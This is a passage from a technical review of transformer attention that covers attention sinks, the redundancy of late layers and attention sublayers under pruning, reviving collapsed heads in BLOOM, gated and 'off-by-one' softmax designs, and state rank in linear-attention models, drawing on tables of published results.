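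Sanyal and colleagues also trained a 24-layer Medium model and an 18-layer Inheritune model for 200,000 steps instead of 100,000, reaching losses of 2.87 and 2.86 respectively. They present this as evidence that the benefit persists with longer training, but that remains an open question because they used batches of 50,000 tokens instead of 394,000. The models were therefore trained on about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the 39 billion in the main experiment.

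Attention rank also doesn't measure the MLP in the same layer, which usually has more parameters than the attention. Both parts mattered in the 16-layer Medium experiments. Copying only the attention weights gave a loss of 2.84, copying only the MLP weights gave 2.85, and copying both gave 2.80, compared with 2.86 from scratch. Copying both lowered the loss by 0.06, twice the sum of the separate reductions. These weights came from the first 16 layers, and nobody has reported the same comparison for lazy layers. That comparison would show whether a collapsed layer's MLP transfers better than its attention.

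In an appendix, Sanyal and colleagues reject the suggestion that Inheritune is just pruning. They argue that it is closer to efficient training methods because it includes retraining and growth. They defend the comparison with models trained from scratch by noting that their other baselines also start from trained weights and that they tested models trained for twice as long. They write that Inheritune outperforms these longer-trained models, but this is true only for Medium and Large, not for XLarge. Inheritune also ties at 2.64 on XLarge with a baseline that copies the first quarter of the reference model's layers twice, so the second quarter brought no measurable benefit there.

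They respond to the criticism that their analysis is too narrow by listing the four datasets and the many models in which they found collapse. But that list covers only the rank measurements. They ran the reuse tests and Inheritune only on GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that repeated rounds of training are expensive and that they haven't yet extended the analysis to MLPs.

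### Removing whole layers without retraining

Most of the evidence for larger models comes from removing layers and testing what is left. Sok and colleagues ranked the layers of four models by average sink score. They kept each model's first and last layers and removed the highest-ranked of the others, including their MLPs, without retraining.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity | Multiple choice |
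|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.2 → 20.0 | 0.648 → 0.589 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.3 → 49.9 | 0.649 → 0.570 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.2 → 64.0 | 0.716 → 0.547 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.7 → 2,018 | 0.673 → 0.390 |

Removing 25 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's layers left it unable to predict ordinary text, with perplexity above 1,000 for all six ways of choosing the layers. The least harmful method removed layers in order from the end of the model but kept the last one. It raised perplexity to 1,203, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.653 to 0.523, so a model can keep much of its score on a multiple-choice exam after losing the ability to model text.

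In Llama, removing layers from the end also gave higher average multiple-choice accuracy than removing them by sink score (0.426 versus 0.390), although the sink score did best in the other three models. A layer's sink score is therefore no better than its position for identifying dispensable layers in Llama.

Retraining can repair some of this damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that retrained models recover up to 90 per cent of their original performance on classification tasks, but much less on tasks that require written reasoning. The gap remained when the pruned models were trained on the original model's own answers to GSM8K. One pruned model still made mistakes in simple arithmetic after training on nearly 100 billion more tokens. Inheritune was evaluated only on prediction loss and short benchmarks, so it hasn't had a comparable test.

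### Removing only the attention

Removing a whole layer also removes its MLP, so it can't show whether the attention alone is redundant. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed attention and MLP sublayers separately. They scored each sublayer by how much it changes the token vectors:

score = 1 − cosine similarity between X and X + f(X)

where X is the sublayer's input and f(X) is what it adds to the residual stream. They removed the sublayers with the lowest scores and did no retraining. The averages below are over eight multiple-choice benchmarks:

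| Removed | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Llama-2-13B (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 69.8 | 68.1 |
| 8 MLPs | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| 8 whole layers | 58.6 | 60.7 |

Removing the attention sublayers did far less damage than removing the MLPs. Much of the damage from removing whole layers therefore comes from losing their MLPs, so collapsed attention is not enough to show that a whole layer is redundant.

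How many attention sublayers can be removed without much loss depends on the model. Llama-3-8B averaged 67.6 on four benchmarks with all 32 of its attention sublayers, 67.4 with eight removed, 65.8 with 12 removed and 55.4 with 16 removed. With 16 removed, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.5 to 38.2. Llama-3-70B's average score did not drop when He and colleagues removed 32 of its 80 attention sublayers, and the model generated text 1.35 times as fast.

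In both models, the deeper sublayers tended to be removed first. Eight of LLaMA-3 8B's attention sublayers are nearly redundant on these benchmarks, even though some of their heads are probably not near rank 1, since Sanyal and colleagues say the model may have no lazy layers.

These results are consistent with the test in which Sok and colleagues removed the attention from 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, although that did far more damage than removing four whole layers with about as many parameters. Llama-3-8B had already failed when half its attention sublayers were removed, so Gemma could be expected to fail when two thirds were.

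He, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* and found that attention sublayers look redundant even in models with random weights. Near rank-1 heads can't explain this, because a GPT-style model with the usual small starting weights has none. The paper gives three causes: sparse attention, token vectors that are already too similar, and attention outputs that are small compared with the residual stream.

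*Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) proposes that some deep attention sublayers learn during training to mute their own contribution. That would fit the no-op explanation of attention sinks. It is also compatible with attention outputs starting small, since they can shrink further in some layers.

Removing attention may do some of its damage by giving the remaining layers vectors of an unfamiliar size. *Hopscotch* (2025) tests a method that learns which attention sublayers to skip and how to rescale the outputs of the others. The method skips up to seven sublayers in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with an average loss of less than 3 per cent. *ShishuLM* (2025) trains models from the start without attention in their top layers, using extra MLPs to compensate.

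#### Tasks that need deep attention

A gentler test than removal is to change only a layer's attention weights and keep its value vectors and MLP. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this in two adjacent layers of LLaMA-3 8B at a time, replacing the weights either with those of the preceding layer or with equal weights for all tokens. Even reusing the preceding layer's weights, the smaller change, could make performance collapse in early layers, whereas equal weights often did little harm in deep layers.

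The sensitive layers extend deeper for some tasks than for others. To keep 90 per cent of its performance, the model needed accurate attention weights only in the early layers for PIQA, in the first half of its layers for MMLU, and in most layers for GSM8K. He and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks, so their results probably overstate how much attention one can remove from a model that has to write out solutions.

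Models that turn a text into a single vector for search also depend more on attention. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that such models lose the ability to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones when they lack attention layers and represent the text with the last token's vector. Only attention can bring information about earlier tokens into that vector. Models that average the vectors of all tokens lose less of this ability.

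### How models use their later layers

Studies of depth suggest why late attention is often dispensable while late layers as a whole are not. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds relative to the size of the residual stream, using ten GSM8K problems. The contributions drop sharply around the middle of the model, most of all for attention, and rise again only in the last few layers.

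Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed little in the layers after it, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, almost nothing changed at later ones. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction and computes little that affects later tokens.

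If later tokens have little use for what the second half of the model computes, the attention heads there have little information to move between tokens, and many of them can put most of their attention on the first token. The MLPs can still refine each token's prediction. This division of labour would also explain the poor results of the reuse tests, because weights that refine a nearly finished prediction are a bad starting point for processing raw embeddings, whatever the rank of their attention matrices.

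Part of the drop occurs because the residual stream grows. In most current models, a normalisation step rescales the input of every sublayer, so at the start of training all the outputs have roughly the same length, while the stream they add to gets longer. Suppose the embedding and every output have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The last of the 160 sublayers in an 80-layer model then adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length √160, or about 12.6, a relative change of 8 per cent. The cosine score that He and colleagues use would be 0.29 for the first sublayer and 0.003 for the last, even though both add the same amount of new information.

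*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) links the weak contribution of late layers to this growth, which can make those layers pass on their input almost unchanged. The growth affects MLPs as well as attention, so it can't by itself explain why the drop is sharpest in attention. But it means a layer can look redundant for reasons unrelated to the rank of its attention matrices.

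Csordás and colleagues found that models did not draw on more layers for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps, which suggests that they do not use depth as needed. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers doing effective work stayed about the same across sizes and was no higher in versions trained to reason at length.

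*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports more mixed results on a task in which models combine a chain of relations. Models used more layers to combine information from different tokens when the chains were longer. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task without trying to preserve general language ability. These models used more layers overall for longer chains and settled on plausible answers earlier for short ones. A model's use of its depth therefore depends partly on its training, and layers that contribute little after ordinary pretraining may still be able to learn more.

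## Recovering capacity by repairing heads or changing the architecture

A removal test can show that a trained model works without a head, but not that the head's capacity is under-used. Capacity is under-used only if the same parameters could lower the loss when trained or connected differently. If the other heads already move all the useful information between tokens, retraining an idle head wouldn't improve the model.

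A sharper test is to retrain idle heads, or change the architecture so that they don't need an attention sink, and see whether the model improves. The comparison model should be trained on the same data with a similar number of trainable parameters, because extra training alone usually improves predictions on similar text. Inheritune doesn't test this because it discards late layers instead of trying to improve them.

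### Repairing heads in BLOOM

Schallon argues that collapsed heads are dormant, not redundant, and tried to revive them in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model. The first pass treated 108 heads in the main band of the heatmap, where sink scores exceed 0.5, and the second treated the 39 collapsed heads that remained elsewhere. Each pass had four steps:

1. Give the selected heads new random query, key and value weights.
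2. Set their parts of the output matrix to zero, so that at first they add nothing to the residual stream.
3. Freeze the rest of the model.
4. Train the selected heads on a corpus of roughly half a million tokens, for a few epochs at most.

The zeros in step 2 don't prevent learning. The output matrix still receives a gradient, because that gradient depends on the head's output before the matrix is applied, and this output isn't zero. Once the output matrix has changed, the other weights receive gradients too.

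Reviving heads seems to require the new random weights. Schallon reports that 15 epochs of training without them revived no heads, which fits the claim by Sanyal and colleagues that collapse is "sticky". But the training used no weight decay, and weight decay could have weakened the sinks.

| | Original | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heads, out of 384 | 242 | 341 | 379 |
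| Perplexity on training text | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity on 12 other prompts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

The head count overstates the recovery. A head is "healthy" if it gives the first token at most half of its attention and its entropy isn't very low. An untrained head with random weights would probably meet this standard. The count does show that brief training didn't turn the heads back into sinks.

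Perplexity on the other prompts rose by a third. Schallon attributes this to the training corpus, a specialised mixture that included code, HTML and philosophical text. As a control, Schallon repeated the first pass on web text from C4, and all 108 heads again became healthy. Perplexity on 50 held-out C4 texts fell from 32.42 to 29.30, whereas the model repaired on the specialised corpus scored 74.11. That model also inserted HTML into its answers and sometimes continued French prompts with Python code.

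The improvement on C4 is the best evidence for the repair, but Schallon doesn't report the perplexity of a model that received the same C4 training without new random weights. BLOOM was first trained on a multilingual corpus, so further training on English web text might have lowered its perplexity on C4 anyway. The 50 texts also contain only 4,024 tokens in total.

Another experiment suggests that the gains aren't specific to collapsed heads. Schallon added head 5 in each of 18 layers to the first pass, although 14 of these heads were healthy. Perplexity on the training text fell to 12.70 within the first epoch, compared with 15.13 from repairing the band alone, but later rose as the model overfitted. Retraining healthy heads seemed to help at least as much, perhaps because it gave the model more weights to fit to a small corpus.

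The experiment also shows that zeroing the 126 selected heads, a third of the model's total, raised perplexity on the training text by 13 per cent before training began, from 16.99 to 19.25. Most of these heads had collapsed, but 14 were healthy and may account for some of the increase. Removing the repaired heads again after training would show directly whether the model had come to use them, but Schallon doesn't report this.

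It is also unclear how many weights the first pass trained. Schallon gives 302 million, the total number of attention weights in the 18 layers, but the 108 heads have only about 113 million. The larger figure may include frozen weights, but if the pass also trained the other heads in those layers, the repair was less targeted than described.

Schallon repaired only one model, from a family that uses ALiBi. A repaired head keeps its fixed ALiBi slope. Heads in LLaMA and Qwen have no such slope, and the collapsed ones don't form the same band. The repair also used very little training compared with pretraining. Every head can still easily become inactive by attending to the first token, so repaired heads could become sinks again if training continued for billions of tokens.

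### An outlet in the softmax

Instead of repairing heads afterwards, a designer can remove the rule that attention weights must sum to 1. The simplest way is to add a term c to the softmax denominator:

Aᵢⱼ = e^sᵢⱼ / (c + e^sᵢ₁ + … + e^sᵢᵢ)

Ordinary softmax has c = 0. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed c = 1, often called "off-by-one" softmax. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use c = eᵇ, where each head learns its own b. The extra term acts like a phantom token with score b and a value vector of zero. If ten tokens all have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each of them 10 per cent of the weight. With c = 1, the phantom token gets 67 per cent and each real token gets 3.3 per cent, so the head's output shrinks to a third of its size.

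Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained small models with and without the learned term, using three random seeds for each:

| Parameters | First-token attention, ordinary softmax | First-token attention, learned term | Attention to the phantom | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 6.0% | 0.5% | 31% | 0.005 |
| 350 million | 11% | 0.7% | 53% | 0.010 |

The learned term almost eliminates the first-token sink, but a reduction of 0.005 in loss lowers perplexity by only about half a per cent. The average at 350 million parameters is unreliable because the three seeds gave loss reductions of 0.001, 0.027 and 0.003.

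The phantom receives about five times as much attention as the first token did, because it gives heads an easier way to be idle. The loss hardly changes, so this is only weak evidence that sinks were limiting the models' capacity much, although these models are small and already had weak sinks. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found that the phantom receives between 34 and 48 per cent of the attention.

### A gate on each head's output

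The other common design keeps ordinary softmax and multiplies the head's output at token i by a gate:

gᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xᵢ·w))

where xᵢ is the token's vector as it enters the layer and w is a vector that the head learns. The gate lies between 0 and 1, so a head can silence itself whatever its attention weights are. A finer version uses a separate gate for each number in the head's output.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of the gate in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. The model has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token.

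| Gate | First-token attention | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One for each output number | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Gating gives much of its benefit even when the attention sink remains. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 leaves first-token attention almost unchanged but gives 48 per cent of the best version's improvement in perplexity. Gates on the value vectors give 78 per cent and shared gates 85 per cent, though about 30 per cent of attention still goes to the first token in both cases.

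Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, a head's value and output matrices multiply together into a single low-rank matrix. A non-linear gate between them lets the head compute functions that no single matrix can. Normalising each head's output instead of gating it also adds non-linearity, with almost no extra parameters, and lowered perplexity to 5.847.

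The added parameters don't explain the gain. Increasing the number of query heads from 32 to 48 added 201 million parameters, as many as the finest gate, but lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.

Wang's results also show that the loss can fall without a weaker attention sink. In the 124-million-parameter models, a gate computed from each value vector lowered the loss by 0.009, more than the learned softmax term did, although first-token attention was slightly higher than in the ordinary model (7.1 against 6.0 per cent). Wang distinguishes abstention, in which a head outputs little because nothing is relevant, from filtering, in which it suppresses particular value vectors because of their content. Using the gate and the softmax term together lowered the loss by 0.011, less than the sum of their separate gains, so their benefits partly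 overlap.

The gate helped less in a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 and raised the MMLU score from 59.1 to 59.6. Gates also made training more stable, so a gated 48-layer model could use a learning rate at which the ungated version diverged.

#### Longer texts

The gated and ungated models differed most when Qiu and colleagues extended the context beyond the training length. At 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning over long texts. The researchers then rescaled the position encoding to extend both models to 128,000 tokens, where the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7.

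Sinks therefore did little visible harm within the training length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rescaling disturbs the scores that sinks depend on and affects gates less, but they don't test this explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that models now deployed differ from the tested ones in both architecture and context length.

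Gates may work less well when added to an already trained model. Shi and colleagues added gates to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning and report that their own method, which masks a tenth of the first token's coordinates, performed consistently better. These models had already learned to rely on sinks, whereas the models in the main gating experiments had gates from the start.

### What a rank heatmap shows in these models

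Several open-weight models already use one of the two designs. According to Fu and colleagues, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 use a learned softmax term, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates. The first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, so the learned term hasn't fully replaced the sink.

With a learned term, the heatmap's rank depends on whether the recorded matrix includes the phantom. The head in the earlier example, which is idle in 90 of 100 rows and attends to a different relevant token in each of the other ten, has an approximate rank of 1 with a first-token sink. If the phantom absorbs nearly all the weight in the idle rows and the software leaves it out of the matrix, those rows are almost zero and the rank rises to 9 or 10, although the head is just as idle as before. If the matrix includes the phantom as an extra column, the rank is 1 again.

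A head that is idle on the whole text can also look active. Suppose it always gives the phantom 99 per cent of its weight and spreads the rest evenly. Without the phantom column, every entry of the matrix is tiny, but rank measures don't depend on overall size, so the approximate rank is above 1. A heatmap for such a model should therefore come with a second one showing the average row sum. Failing the check that every row sums to 1 doesn't indicate an error here.

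With a gate, each row of the attention matrix still sums to 1, but training no longer pushes idle heads to attend to the first token. In Qiu and colleagues' best gated model, first-token attention averages 4.8 per cent, so at most about 6 per cent of heads can give the first token 75 per cent or more of their weight. Most of the near rank-1 cells should therefore disappear from the heatmap. But when the gate is almost closed, the attention weights hardly affect the output, so their rank is a poor guide to what the head does. If each head has one gate, one can multiply each row of the attention matrix by its gate before computing the rank. If each output number has its own gate, measuring the gated output is better.

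Fu and colleagues provide a measure for comparing models with first-token sinks, phantom tokens or gates. A sink with a value vector close to zero only scales down a head's output, so the factor (1 − weight on the sink) plays the same role as an explicit gate. The measure is the average of this factor.

### Whether the heads do more work

By this measure, removing the sink doesn't make inactive heads contribute more. Fu and colleagues plotted the average gate for every head in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next-80B. In all three, some heads were consistently active and many others contributed little. Qiu and colleagues found something similar in head outputs. Gating reduced their average absolute value from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the value in the ungated model, so the gate had largely taken over the sink's function.

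Fu and colleagues then tried to make models use their heads more evenly. They added a penalty to the training loss based on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the heads' average gates in a layer divided by their mean. A layer of four heads with gates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a coefficient of 1.15, while four heads at 0.3 have a coefficient of 0. They trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the loss in bits per byte of text:

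| Attention | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.7243 | 0.7198 |
| Learned softmax term | 0.7226 | 0.7202 |
| Gate on head output | 0.7232 | 0.7197 |

For ordinary softmax, the penalty reduced the loss by 0.0045, while adding the learned term reduced it by 0.0017. With the penalty, the three designs had almost the same loss. So uneven use of heads seems to have raised the loss in these models more than the sink itself did.

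The penalty also helped existing models. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same reasoning data with and without it. They exempted the most active heads in each layer to avoid disrupting what those heads had learned. Llama averaged 59.0 with the penalty and 56.5 without it on six reasoning benchmarks, and 44.0 and 40.5 on six long-document tasks. Qwen3-4B gained less, 0.5 points on the reasoning benchmarks and 1.3 on the long-document tasks. But Llama's score on TriviaQA fell from 46.3 to 41.8.

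This is better evidence of under-used capacity than the BLOOM repair, because the compared models had the same training data and architecture. It is still only indirect evidence about near rank-1 heads, because the penalty is satisfied when all heads are equally idle, and Fu and colleagues don't report how it changed the rank of any attention matrix. The gains from training at 2 billion parameters are also small, so repeated runs would be useful.

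### State rank in linear attention

Some models avoid softmax in most of their layers. Qwen3-Next combines gated softmax layers with linear attention, in which each head stores the past in a matrix of fixed size, called its state. In the simplest version, the head updates its state S at token t and then reads from it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

output = Sₜᵀqₜ

where qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the token's query, key and value, written as columns. Qwen3-Next uses a more elaborate update that can also correct or forget what the state contains. Each update adds a matrix of rank 1, so after t tokens the state has rank at most t, and never more than the head size of 128.

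*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* reports that the linear-attention heads in Qwen3-Next split into two groups of roughly equal size. In one group, the state's rank rises towards its upper bound as the text gets longer, and in the other it stays low. Heads stayed in the same group throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics, except on repetitive inputs, which made the ranks oscillate and fall.

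The researchers removed each group in turn from two versions of the model. Needle in a Haystack tests whether a model can find one fact in a long text:

| Version | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle in a Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| | High-rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| | Low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | None | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
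| | High-rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| | Low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

The model clearly needs the low-rank group. The paper's other conclusion, that the high-rank heads are largely redundant, is less certain. Every score is a multiple of 1/32 after rounding, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, without its high-rank heads, the Instruct version would have answered one fewer retrieval question correctly, but the Thinking version would have answered nine fewer. The researchers suggest that high-rank heads store so much that their contents interfere, while low-rank heads store information selectively, but they don't test this directly.

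These results don't imply that near rank-1 softmax heads are important, because the state is different from an attention matrix. The state combines keys and values and doesn't involve queries. The closest equivalent to an attention matrix in linear attention is the matrix of query-key dot products with the causal mask applied.

The simple state can have a high rank while the table of query-key dot products has rank 1, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a text has 128 tokens whose keys are all at right angles to one another, as are their values. The state then has rank 128. If every query equals the first key, every token reads only the first value, and the table has rank 1. If instead all the values are the same vector and each query equals its own token's key, the table has rank 128 but the state has rank 1.

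The cut-offs also differ. The study of Qwen3-Next counts every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest, so a state can have a high rank by this measure even if its approximate rank is 1.
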